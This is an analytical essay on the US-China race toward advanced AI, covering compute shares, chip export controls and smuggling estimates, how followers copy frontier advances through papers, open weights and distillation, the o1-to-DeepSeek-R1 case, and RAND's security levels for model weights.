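China's share of compute depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That excludes chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives a share of about 11% measured by electricity use, and assumes it will reach 15% by 2031. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because China's data are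 opaque. The investment figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. For example, a national AI fund was among DeepSeek's backers.

Electricity does not seem to be holding China back. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 170 megawatts of power for its computers but only about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

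National totals may still understate how far China could respond in an emergency, because it spreads its chips across many companies. China probably had just under two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right. Saif Khan, a former White House official quoted in The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, said in January that a typical American frontier company owned about as many. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of some 20,000 chips, which is about 1% of the national total. In a transcript of the same meeting translated by The Low Down (2026), Liang complains that far too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model.

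A government that forced these companies to pool their chips could multiply the compute of its best laboratory without buying anything. The gain would be smaller than the total amount of compute suggests, because chips from different makers do not work well together on a single training run and the other companies would have to stop serving customers. The different chips could still be used for separate experiments. The United States could do something similar, since Epoch AI notes that its top laboratories also leave much of the world's compute unused. But advocates of racing should worry about pooling more than any other response, because a shortage of new chips would not prevent it.

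### How long the shortage may last

China is responding, with Huawei expected to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. But Nvidia should make 5.9 million that year, each on average about seven times as powerful as a Huawei chip. Even on its most generous assumptions, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total computing power at 6% of Nvidia's. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has been using up stocks of foreign memory, and with only Chinese memory its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

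After that, the weakness of the chips themselves matters more. American controls keep China from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. Until then, it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

Racing could let the United States reach advanced AI before China catches up in chips, a benefit that the retained share does not measure. Suppose China would catch up in the early 2030s, ending the American lead. If both countries would otherwise reach advanced AI in 2033, bringing both dates forward to 2029 could put the United States first even if it retained none of the months gained. A small acceleration would help much less. If the lead were shrinking by two months a year, arriving three months sooner would preserve only half a month of it. The argument is also weaker if advanced AI is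 likely before 2030 anyway.

### Export controls since 2022

The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before the US government required a licence for it in April 2025. The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives this history along with an estimate of smuggling.

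That estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The researchers first took the nearly 300,000 covered by indictments and press reports and had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, which gave about 530,000. They also estimated the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells, which gave about 700,000. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the median estimate and most of it at the top of the range. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

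In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than the H20 though not Nvidia's best. A rule issued in January 2026 capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers and required independent testing, and the US government also charged a 25% tariff. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s, and PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) reported in March that Beijing had approved imports, but it let in few. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 does roughly as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had about two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's production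 for the year. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips of this generation in the quarter to late October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

Chinese companies had also been renting chips they could not buy. After 2023, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries bought Nvidia chips and sold time on them to customers in China, which was legal, or at least seemed to be (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company substantial computing power, with a threshold that works out at roughly 760 H100s (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with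 an exception for American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*).

### How many months the controls have cost China

Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead when the controls began. By July 2026 the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. The controls should be judged against the lead the United States would have had without them, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that they failed. China also had chips that it stockpiled, smuggled or rented, so it has not yet experienced the full shortage.

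Nobody can observe how China would have done without export controls, so any estimate of their effect in months depends on a rule for converting compute into time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years. It cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of one of Nvidia's better chips, the ratio would fall to about two.

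If each tenfold advantage adds the same number of months to the lead, a twofold advantage adds 30% as many. Controls that hold the ratio at ten instead of two would then add between 8 and 17 months. That estimate is probably too high, because the same rule implies that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of at least a year, and the measured lead in released models is about seven months. If a tenfold advantage gives a seven-month lead, the controls add about five months.

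The minutes give another way to calibrate the rule. DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute, which would put the delay from the controls at six to ten months. Liang blamed the shortage of computing power for "all the differences" in talent, models and applications. But he was asking investors to pay for more of it, and elsewhere in the meeting he said that American laboratories had started earlier on collecting high-quality examples for the last stages of training, and that DeepSeek needed time to catch up there more than it needed money or chips. If late starts like this explain part of the gap, the controls have set China back fewer months than these calculations suggest.

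All three figures are rough, and they assume that compute determines the lead. The rule also leaves out copying, including distillation, which lets a developer make up for scarce compute by training on a stronger model's outputs. A Chinese laboratory with more chips would need to copy less, so it might gain less from the extra chips than the rule predicts.

### The case that controls help China

Opponents of the controls say that scarcity has led Chinese developers to do more with less and created a market for Chinese chips. Meituan's LongCat model is good evidence for this view. The company says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and designed it to need less computation and to work around the chips' limited memory. Cunningham finds the account plausible, though LongCat ranks below the leading models. He concludes that controls slow Chinese developers and raise their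 costs, but increasingly affect how they build models rather than whether they can. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, in a report covered by The Straits Times, also credits Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic chips, and thinks it makes the controls' usefulness doubtful.

The Astral Codex Ten essay answers that researchers in both countries were already trying as hard as they could to save compute, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones when you count the chips properly. DeepSeek seems to prefer Nvidia. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said his competitors need Huawei's chips more than he does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he buys from Huawei mainly to support a domestic supplier.

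It is harder to say whether the controls created China's chip industry. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that selling American chips would not hold Huawei back, because Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers anyway. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s fits that prediction. But the earlier controls may be why Beijing is so determined not to depend on Nvidia. If so, they sped up Chinese chipmaking, and China could regain in the 2030s some of the months it lost to them in the 2020s.

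The refusal is also some evidence against the view that China is racing as fast as it can. In 2026 China left a large amount of compute in a warehouse to protect its own manufacturers. A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably have taken the chips.

### Taking months from the rival

Advocates of racing often combine two policies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, describes staying ahead as a matter of going "full steam while hindering your competition". Going full steam speeds up the preferred side, while hindering the competition slows the rival, and the two have different effects on the date. If the preferred side gains a months, of which it retains a share r, and the rival loses d months, then

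new lead = old lead + (a × r) + d

Delaying the rival by a month adds a full month to the lead, just as a month gained does when the retained share is 100%. The next table again starts from a seven-month lead with an uncertainty of twelve months.

| Policy | New lead (months) | Chance of being first | Average date of first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.0 | 72.0% | – |
| Speed up by 3 months, retain all | 10.0 | 79.8% | 2.3 months sooner |
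| Speed up by 3 months, retain 30% | 7.9 | 74.5% | 2.8 months sooner |
| Slow the rival by 3 months | 10.0 | 79.8% | 0.7 months later |
| Speed up by 3 (retain 30%) and slow the rival by 3 | 10.9 | 81.8% | 2.1 months sooner |

Slowing the rival by three months raises the preferred side's chance of being first as much as a three-month speedup that the preferred side retains in full as lead. Slowing the rival also makes advanced AI arrive slightly later on average, because the rival takes longer in the cases where it would have won. If the preferred side retains 30% of its speedup as lead, it would have to speed up by ten months to get the same lead, and advanced AI would arrive about nine months sooner.

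Selling chips to China could shrink the American lead far more than safety laws would. The Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training, so an American model that could have been 10 times as large as China's best would be 9.8 times as large. By the essay's conversion rule, that would set the United States back three to six days, compared with 8 to 17 months for allowing chip sales. The rule may exaggerate the value of compute, but it would do so for both policies, so chip sales would still cause the larger setback by far. On this argument, anyone who opposes safety rules for fear of China has a stronger reason to oppose selling it chips.

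Export controls do not completely separate the two policies. Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone who wants them, so a chip that China doesn't get may go to an American laboratory. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the November rule would not reduce the company's total revenue because of its backlog of orders. If so, American developers would speed up a little as Chinese ones slowed down, and advanced AI might not arrive any later.

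### What the rival can do in return

China has already retaliated once with some success. SemiAnalysis recounts that it cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to get them back. The dispute may not have slowed American AI much, but it weakened the controls. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

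If the rival retaliates by delaying the preferred side, the lead shrinks by the length of that delay. Suppose the rival loses three months and its retaliation delays the preferred side by one. The lead then grows from seven months to nine, and the preferred side's chance of being first rises from 72% to 77.3%, compared with 79.8% without retaliation. If the retaliation delays the preferred side by three months, its chance returns to 72%. Its position in the race is then no worse than before, but advanced AI arrives three months later.

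The most damaging reply would interrupt chip production in Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the chips in the world's AI data centres. This would also hurt China, whose economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as America's, according to an Epoch AI estimate. But American AI developers depend on a steady supply of new Taiwanese chips, which the controls already deny to most of their Chinese competitors. The more the controls cut China off from those chips, the less its own laboratories have to lose if production stops.

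## How followers copy advances at the frontier

A chip shortage can stop a rival from speeding up in response to its opponent, but does less to stop it from copying. A fast follower stays close behind the leader by reproducing its advances at lower cost, and much of this copying requires no theft. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is roughly China's plan. China hopes to trail by one or two years instead of four or five by smuggling chips and stealing American advances, and to make up for the remaining gap by putting AI to work sooner in factories and weapons. The essay bases this mostly on private conversations, so the figures are rough, but they imply that smuggling and copying together would cut China's lag by about three years.

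### What passes through each channel

As soon as the leader announces that something works, a follower knows which of many research directions is worth pursuing, but it still has to find the method.

Followers can learn a new method from published papers, but its developers decide how long to wait before publishing. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which uses it, a year later. American companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition as one reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months.

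A follower can run, study and further train an open-weight model from the day it is released. Open-weight models now spread advances mainly from China to the United States. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its own model, Inkling. So when Chinese laboratories speed up, American ones get some of the benefit.

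Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, and they can use it immediately. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so this knowledge moves easily between American companies. It moves to Chinese companies less often. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, but most of the Chinese-origin researchers in a study that Zilan Qian cites stayed at American institutions.

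Suppliers that serve several laboratories learn what each is working on. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which sells training data. Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale, and that Scale's customers feared Meta would learn their research priorities. Chinese laboratories may have less access to Western data sellers, but Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that this is not a fundamental obstacle, because China has plenty of experts who could produce data of the same quality.

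Distillation lets a follower copy a model's abilities without having its weights or training recipe. The follower sends questions to the leader's public service and trains its own model on the answers, so it can start as soon as the service opens. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax was distilling one Claude model when Anthropic released a newer one, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It still had to train on the answers, which takes much longer than a day. Anthropic's terms of service forbid this kind of copying, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but distillation is an ordinary technique that laboratories also use to make smaller versions of their own models.

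### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case of followers copying a frontier advance began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. It was the first widely available reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI reported that the full version solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%.

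OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks later, and Alibaba followed within days. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview and less than seven weeks after the full version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam, compared with 79.2% for the full o1.

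DeepSeek also published its method. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program checks which are correct. Each answer then receives a score:

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes the model more likely to write answers with positive scores. For example, if right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A version that DeepSeek trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 71% on the exam.

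It is hard to say how much of this DeepSeek owed to OpenAI. DeepSeek had described the scoring method in a paper in February 2024, seven months before o1. OpenAI's announcement showed that a much larger investment in this kind of training was worthwhile, but not how to make it work. DeepSeek reported that it had also tried two methods many outsiders assumed OpenAI used, searching through trees of possible steps and grading each step separately, and that neither worked well. Some of DeepSeek's progress would therefore have happened without o1, so the leakage share should include only the part that o1 brought forward.

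People also dispute whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. David Sacks claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that R1 came from the first highly publicised distillation attack, and pointed to DeepSeek's own account of using external data. But in the version of its paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, though many web pages in its data contained them.

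Copying R1 was much easier than copying o1, because DeepSeek published R1's weights. DeepSeek itself used 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. One of the Alibaba models scored 72.6% on the exam after this distillation, compared with 47% after reinforcement learning alone. A Stanford-led team then trained another model from Alibaba on only 1,000 examples of reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the resulting model, s1, scored 57% on the exam, ahead of the o1 preview at 45%. Most of s1's ability came from the original Alibaba model, which had cost vastly more to train.

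The same experiments suggest a limit to copying. DeepSeek concluded from them that going beyond the current frontier might still require larger models and more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had announced o3, its next reasoning model, a month before R1 came out. Eight months after o3's release, no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch AI's index. Followers therefore matched the first reasoning model quickly, at least in mathematics, but took longer with the next one.

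### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had already told Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

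Anthropic's counts grew quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives its first count for Alibaba as 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million, the most Anthropic had measured from one company. The report attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report. Some of the increase may come from better detection. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had also been forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude and keeping the answers, so not all of these exchanges used questions the companies had written for training.

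In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of systematic extraction since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The science adviser Michael Kratsios had been more reserved in an earlier White House memo, from April. He thought that foreign copies could not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS reports that he also said the copies could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

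The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and neither it nor DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax answered CNBC, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the account records belong to Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls. But MiniMax's quick switch to a new model, and the account data that Anthropic says leads to particular researchers, would be odd details to invent, so the campaigns probably did happen on a large scale. Fortune (2026) also raises the question of where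 illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins.

### How much distillation helps

None of these disclosures measures how far Chinese progress depends on distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, because more answers probably add little after some point. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to make its small copies of R1, and s1 needed only 1,000 examples. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

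Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, doubts this. He says developers use distilled data mostly to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large improvements. He adds that Zyphra distils too, because answers from a model are far cheaper than answers from human experts and nearly as good. On this view, a ban on distillation would raise followers' costs more than it would slow them down.

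Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits of distillation are uneven. A laboratory that lacks a full training process for some skill can improve enormously by taking data from the leading model, but most distillation is the more routine work of using a model to clean up and refine data the laboratory already has. Reasoning may be among the skills that benefit most. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one where American laboratories lead most clearly, and finds a deliberate effort in Chinese research papers to distil it.

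Comparing compute with the measured lag gives a rough upper limit on how much copying helps. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Astral Codex Ten's rule equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The lead in released models is only about seven months, so Chinese laboratories are 5 to 17 months closer than the rule predicts. All forms of copying together could explain the difference, but the rule may exaggerate the value of compute, in which case copying explains less.

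Distillation also needs chips. Even s1, which took little training, began with an existing large model. Anthropic argues that restricting chips therefore limits distillation as well as direct training. If so, the chip shortage that keeps the rival's reaction share low may also lower its leakage share. However, the think tank CNAS (2026) describes distillation as one way Chinese developers try to overcome that shortage.

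### What it costs to catch up

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from American companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They found that, on average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as developing the original. Patents gave limited protection, as competitors imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

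Mansfield then asked 100 American companies how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. He reported in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) that rivals usually knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Manufacturing processes leaked more slowly than products. Rivals learned from suppliers, customers, patents, conversations among engineers, staff who changed jobs, and products they took apart. Distillation resembles taking a product apart, except that a follower doesn't have to buy the product and dismantle it.

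Matching an existing AI model quickly becomes easier, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range from 5 to 14 months. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested a far faster decline for followers in a rough analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Ho and colleagues judged models by how well they predict text, while Scher looked at how much compute later models needed to match the test scores of earlier ones, which also counts gains from better data and distillation.

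A simple formula turns these rates into a lag. Suppose the leader uses k times as much compute as the follower has. If the compute needed to match the leader's model halves e times a month, and the follower's own compute doubles c times a month, then

months to catch up = log₂(k) / (e + c)

The table applies the formula to a follower with a tenth or a twentieth of the leader's compute.

| Compute needed to match the leader | Follower's compute | Lag with a tenth | Lag with a twentieth |
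|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 8 months | constant | 27 months | 35 months |
| Halves every 8 months | doubles every 6 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Falls 60-fold a year | constant | 7 months | 9 months |
| Falls 60-fold a year | doubles every 6 months | 5 months | 7 months |

The second row fits DeepSeek's reported estimate that it was 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the compute. The last two rows better fit the seven-month lag in released models. We therefore can't tell from the formula which rate is right, but it shows why a large compute advantage need not give a long lead.

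Ho's and Scher's rates also give an estimate of leakage, the share of a leader's speedup that passes to followers. Suppose the leader doubles its compute once, on top of its usual growth. If compute normally doubles every six months and new methods reduce the compute the leader needs at Ho's rate, the leader arrives 3.4 months sooner. A follower whose compute also doubles every six months, and whose needs fall at Scher's rate, then takes only 1.5 months longer to catch up, so it arrives 1.9 months sooner. The leader keeps about 44% of its gain. If the follower's needs fell only as fast as the leader's, the leader would keep all of it. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that even a speedup that comes entirely from more chips can leak if followers can reach a known result with less compute.

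### When the follower is always a fixed time behind

Suppose a rival can copy the leader's latest advance exactly f months after it appears, and would otherwise reach advanced AI by itself at some later date. Then

rival's arrival = the earlier of (leader's arrival + f) and (rival's unaided arrival)

In the next table, f is seven months and the rival would arrive unaided in month 60.

| Leader arrives | Rival arrives | First | Leader's margin |
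|---|---|---|---|
| month 30 | month 37 | leader | 7 months |
| month 36 | month 43 | leader | 7 months |
| month 53 | month 60 | leader | 7 months |
| month 58 | month 60 | leader | 2 months |
| month 62 | month 60 | rival | −2 months |

A leader that expects to arrive in month 36 gains no lead over this rival by arriving in month 30, because both dates move by six months and the retained share is zero. The leader could also take 17 months longer without losing any of its lead, because the rival would still be waiting for something to copy. To lengthen its lead, it has to slow copying, for example by keeping more secrets. Speed would help only if dominance depended on a gap in capability, because faster progress creates a larger gap over the same seven months.

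Measurements of the gap don't show whether followers depend on copying the leader. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. If followers copy with a fixed lag, the two are equal, and the gap measured today would also be how much later the follower reaches advanced AI. But two developers working independently at the same speed would also stay seven months apart. The difference would appear only if the leader changed its pace. If the leader were delayed by six months, a follower that only copied would be delayed too, while an independent one would almost catch up. No leader has yet slowed down for long enough to test this.

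Gan works out what would happen if all laboratories published their capability findings immediately. They would all work from one shared frontier, and its pace would depend on the average of their research shares. If one of N laboratories raised its research share, the average would rise by 1/N of that increase, and every laboratory would arrive earlier by the same amount. Each laboratory would therefore have a 1/N chance of winning the prize whatever it did.

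The only reward for racing is then an earlier payoff. Each laboratory also has a reason to count all of the danger its research adds, because that research changes everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion. It therefore weighs earlier arrival against danger as the whole industry would. In the baseline with three laboratories, the average research share falls from 50% to 0.06%, and the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If the prize stopped rewarding speed but findings stayed private, the share would fall less, to 0.33%, because each laboratory would still ignore two thirds of the danger it caused.

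The size of that slowdown depends on how dangerous Gan assumes racing to be, but the result about getting ahead doesn't. He notes that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come with a delay, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what the laboratories publish. A delay restores some of the advantage of being first. If every finding reached a single rival after seven months, Gan's rule for the prize would give the leader a 63% chance of winning it, however fast the leader worked.

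Copying might also slow the leaders down. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that American companies have to earn back billions in training costs, while companies that distil their models can charge less for the resulting models or give them away. If this leaves the leaders with less money for the next model, a rival that depends on copying them also has to wait longer. But American companies have so far kept raising their spending on compute, which suggests that the effect is small.

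### Where copying stops

Followers have been quickest to match what people can see and test. Government evaluators found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 were further behind American models than they appeared to be on well-known public tests. Anything that depends on equipment, such as chipmaking, takes much longer to copy. This is consistent with Mansfield's finding that information about manufacturing processes leaks more slowly than information about products.

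A follower's chance of overtaking the leader depends on how much of its own research it does. A model that only imitates another's answers is unlikely to surpass it, but every leading Chinese laboratory also does its own research, and distillation frees up money and chips for that work. Wildeford argues that distillation also gives a follower a better starting point for building its next models, because developers increasingly use AI to do AI research. Astral Codex Ten claims that in other industries China has repeatedly taken foreign technology and then made better versions. China has not done this at the frontier of AI, at least as measured by Epoch AI's index.

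A follower's best chance comes if the leader gets stuck. Suppose the last step to advanced AI is a breakthrough that nobody can copy in advance, and that any laboratory ready to attempt it takes 12 months on average, with the same chance of success each month. The leader is ready first, and the follower reaches the same point seven months later by copying. There is a 44% chance that the leader succeeds in those seven months. If it doesn't, the two are equally likely to succeed first from then on, so the leader's overall chance of being first is 72%.

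If the leader speeds up the earlier steps and reaches the last one six months sooner, so does the follower, and the leader's chance of finishing first stays at 72%. If the leader instead shortens its own average wait for the last step from 12 months to 10, its chance rises to 77%. An advocate of racing should therefore care a great deal about which part of the research goes faster. It is hard to know in advance which steps a rival won't be able to copy, though work that needs enormous amounts of compute is a reasonable guess.

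American laboratories now publish much less, but there is no clear sign that this has lengthened the lag. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, and a Chinese model passed it after 14 months. Later models stayed ahead for less time on average, even though their developers were just as secretive. Distillation grew over the same years and may have replaced some of what followers used to learn from papers. Chinese laboratories also became better at research. The lag might have been even shorter without the secrecy, so these figures do not show that secrecy failed to slow followers.

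Laboratories can make distillation harder, but probably cannot stop it while they sell access to their models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CNBC that distillation was very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down, according to Adevărul. He also said that Moonshot used the newest version of Claude without permission in developing Kimi K3. If he meant Claude Fable 5, Moonshot collected Claude's answers, trained on them and released its model within 37 days.

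Keeping a model off the market works better against distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A laboratory that built advanced AI could also withhold it, giving up the revenue from selling it, and a rival would then have to steal the model to get it.

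## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A thief can take a model or method that the leader has kept to itself, so one successful theft could erase most of a lead at once. Imitators have to wait until the leader releases something, and distillation yields only a model's answers.

A theft also erases more of a longer lead. Suppose a theft always leaves the leader one month ahead. A leader that was seven months ahead would lose six months. If it had sped up by three months first, it would have been ten months ahead and would lose nine. The rival gains those three extra months too, so the leader's retained share for them is zero. A rival that is further behind also has a stronger reason to steal.

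### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without repeating the research or the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief still needs chips to run the model and has to know its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal.

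A stolen model also goes out of date when the leader finishes its next one, and the thief then has to build something as good or steal again. Like other copying, theft can change who reaches advanced AI first only if the rival then finishes the remaining work before the leader does.

Stolen methods are more useful for that remaining work. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can apply a method to every model it trains afterwards. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a new model to run, but could have improved all the models it trained later.

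A thief needs enough compute, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method. A thief without these can still sell the method to someone better equipped, or use it to fix a single weakness. Some methods are worth stealing for only a few weeks, because other researchers soon discover them independently.

If a rival's methods are a year out of date, stealing all of the leader's could save it about nine months, by a rough calculation. This assumes that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, so the rival needs 2.8 times as much compute as the leader. If its compute doubles every six months, it would take nine months to grow by that much. Situational Awareness expects the American advantage in methods to become equivalent to having a computing cluster ten times as large, or even a hundred times. At the same rate of growth, a rival would need 20 months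 to make up a tenfold advantage.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with about 30 experts, defines five levels of security for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a laboratory could expect to stop.

| Level | Attackers that the laboratory can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
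| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the laboratory's own staff |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in most of the few operations they treat as top priority |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that a laboratory would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND (2024) also listed urgent measures when it announced the report, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems. RAND thought all of these measures were feasible within a year, but laboratories had not widely adopted any of them.

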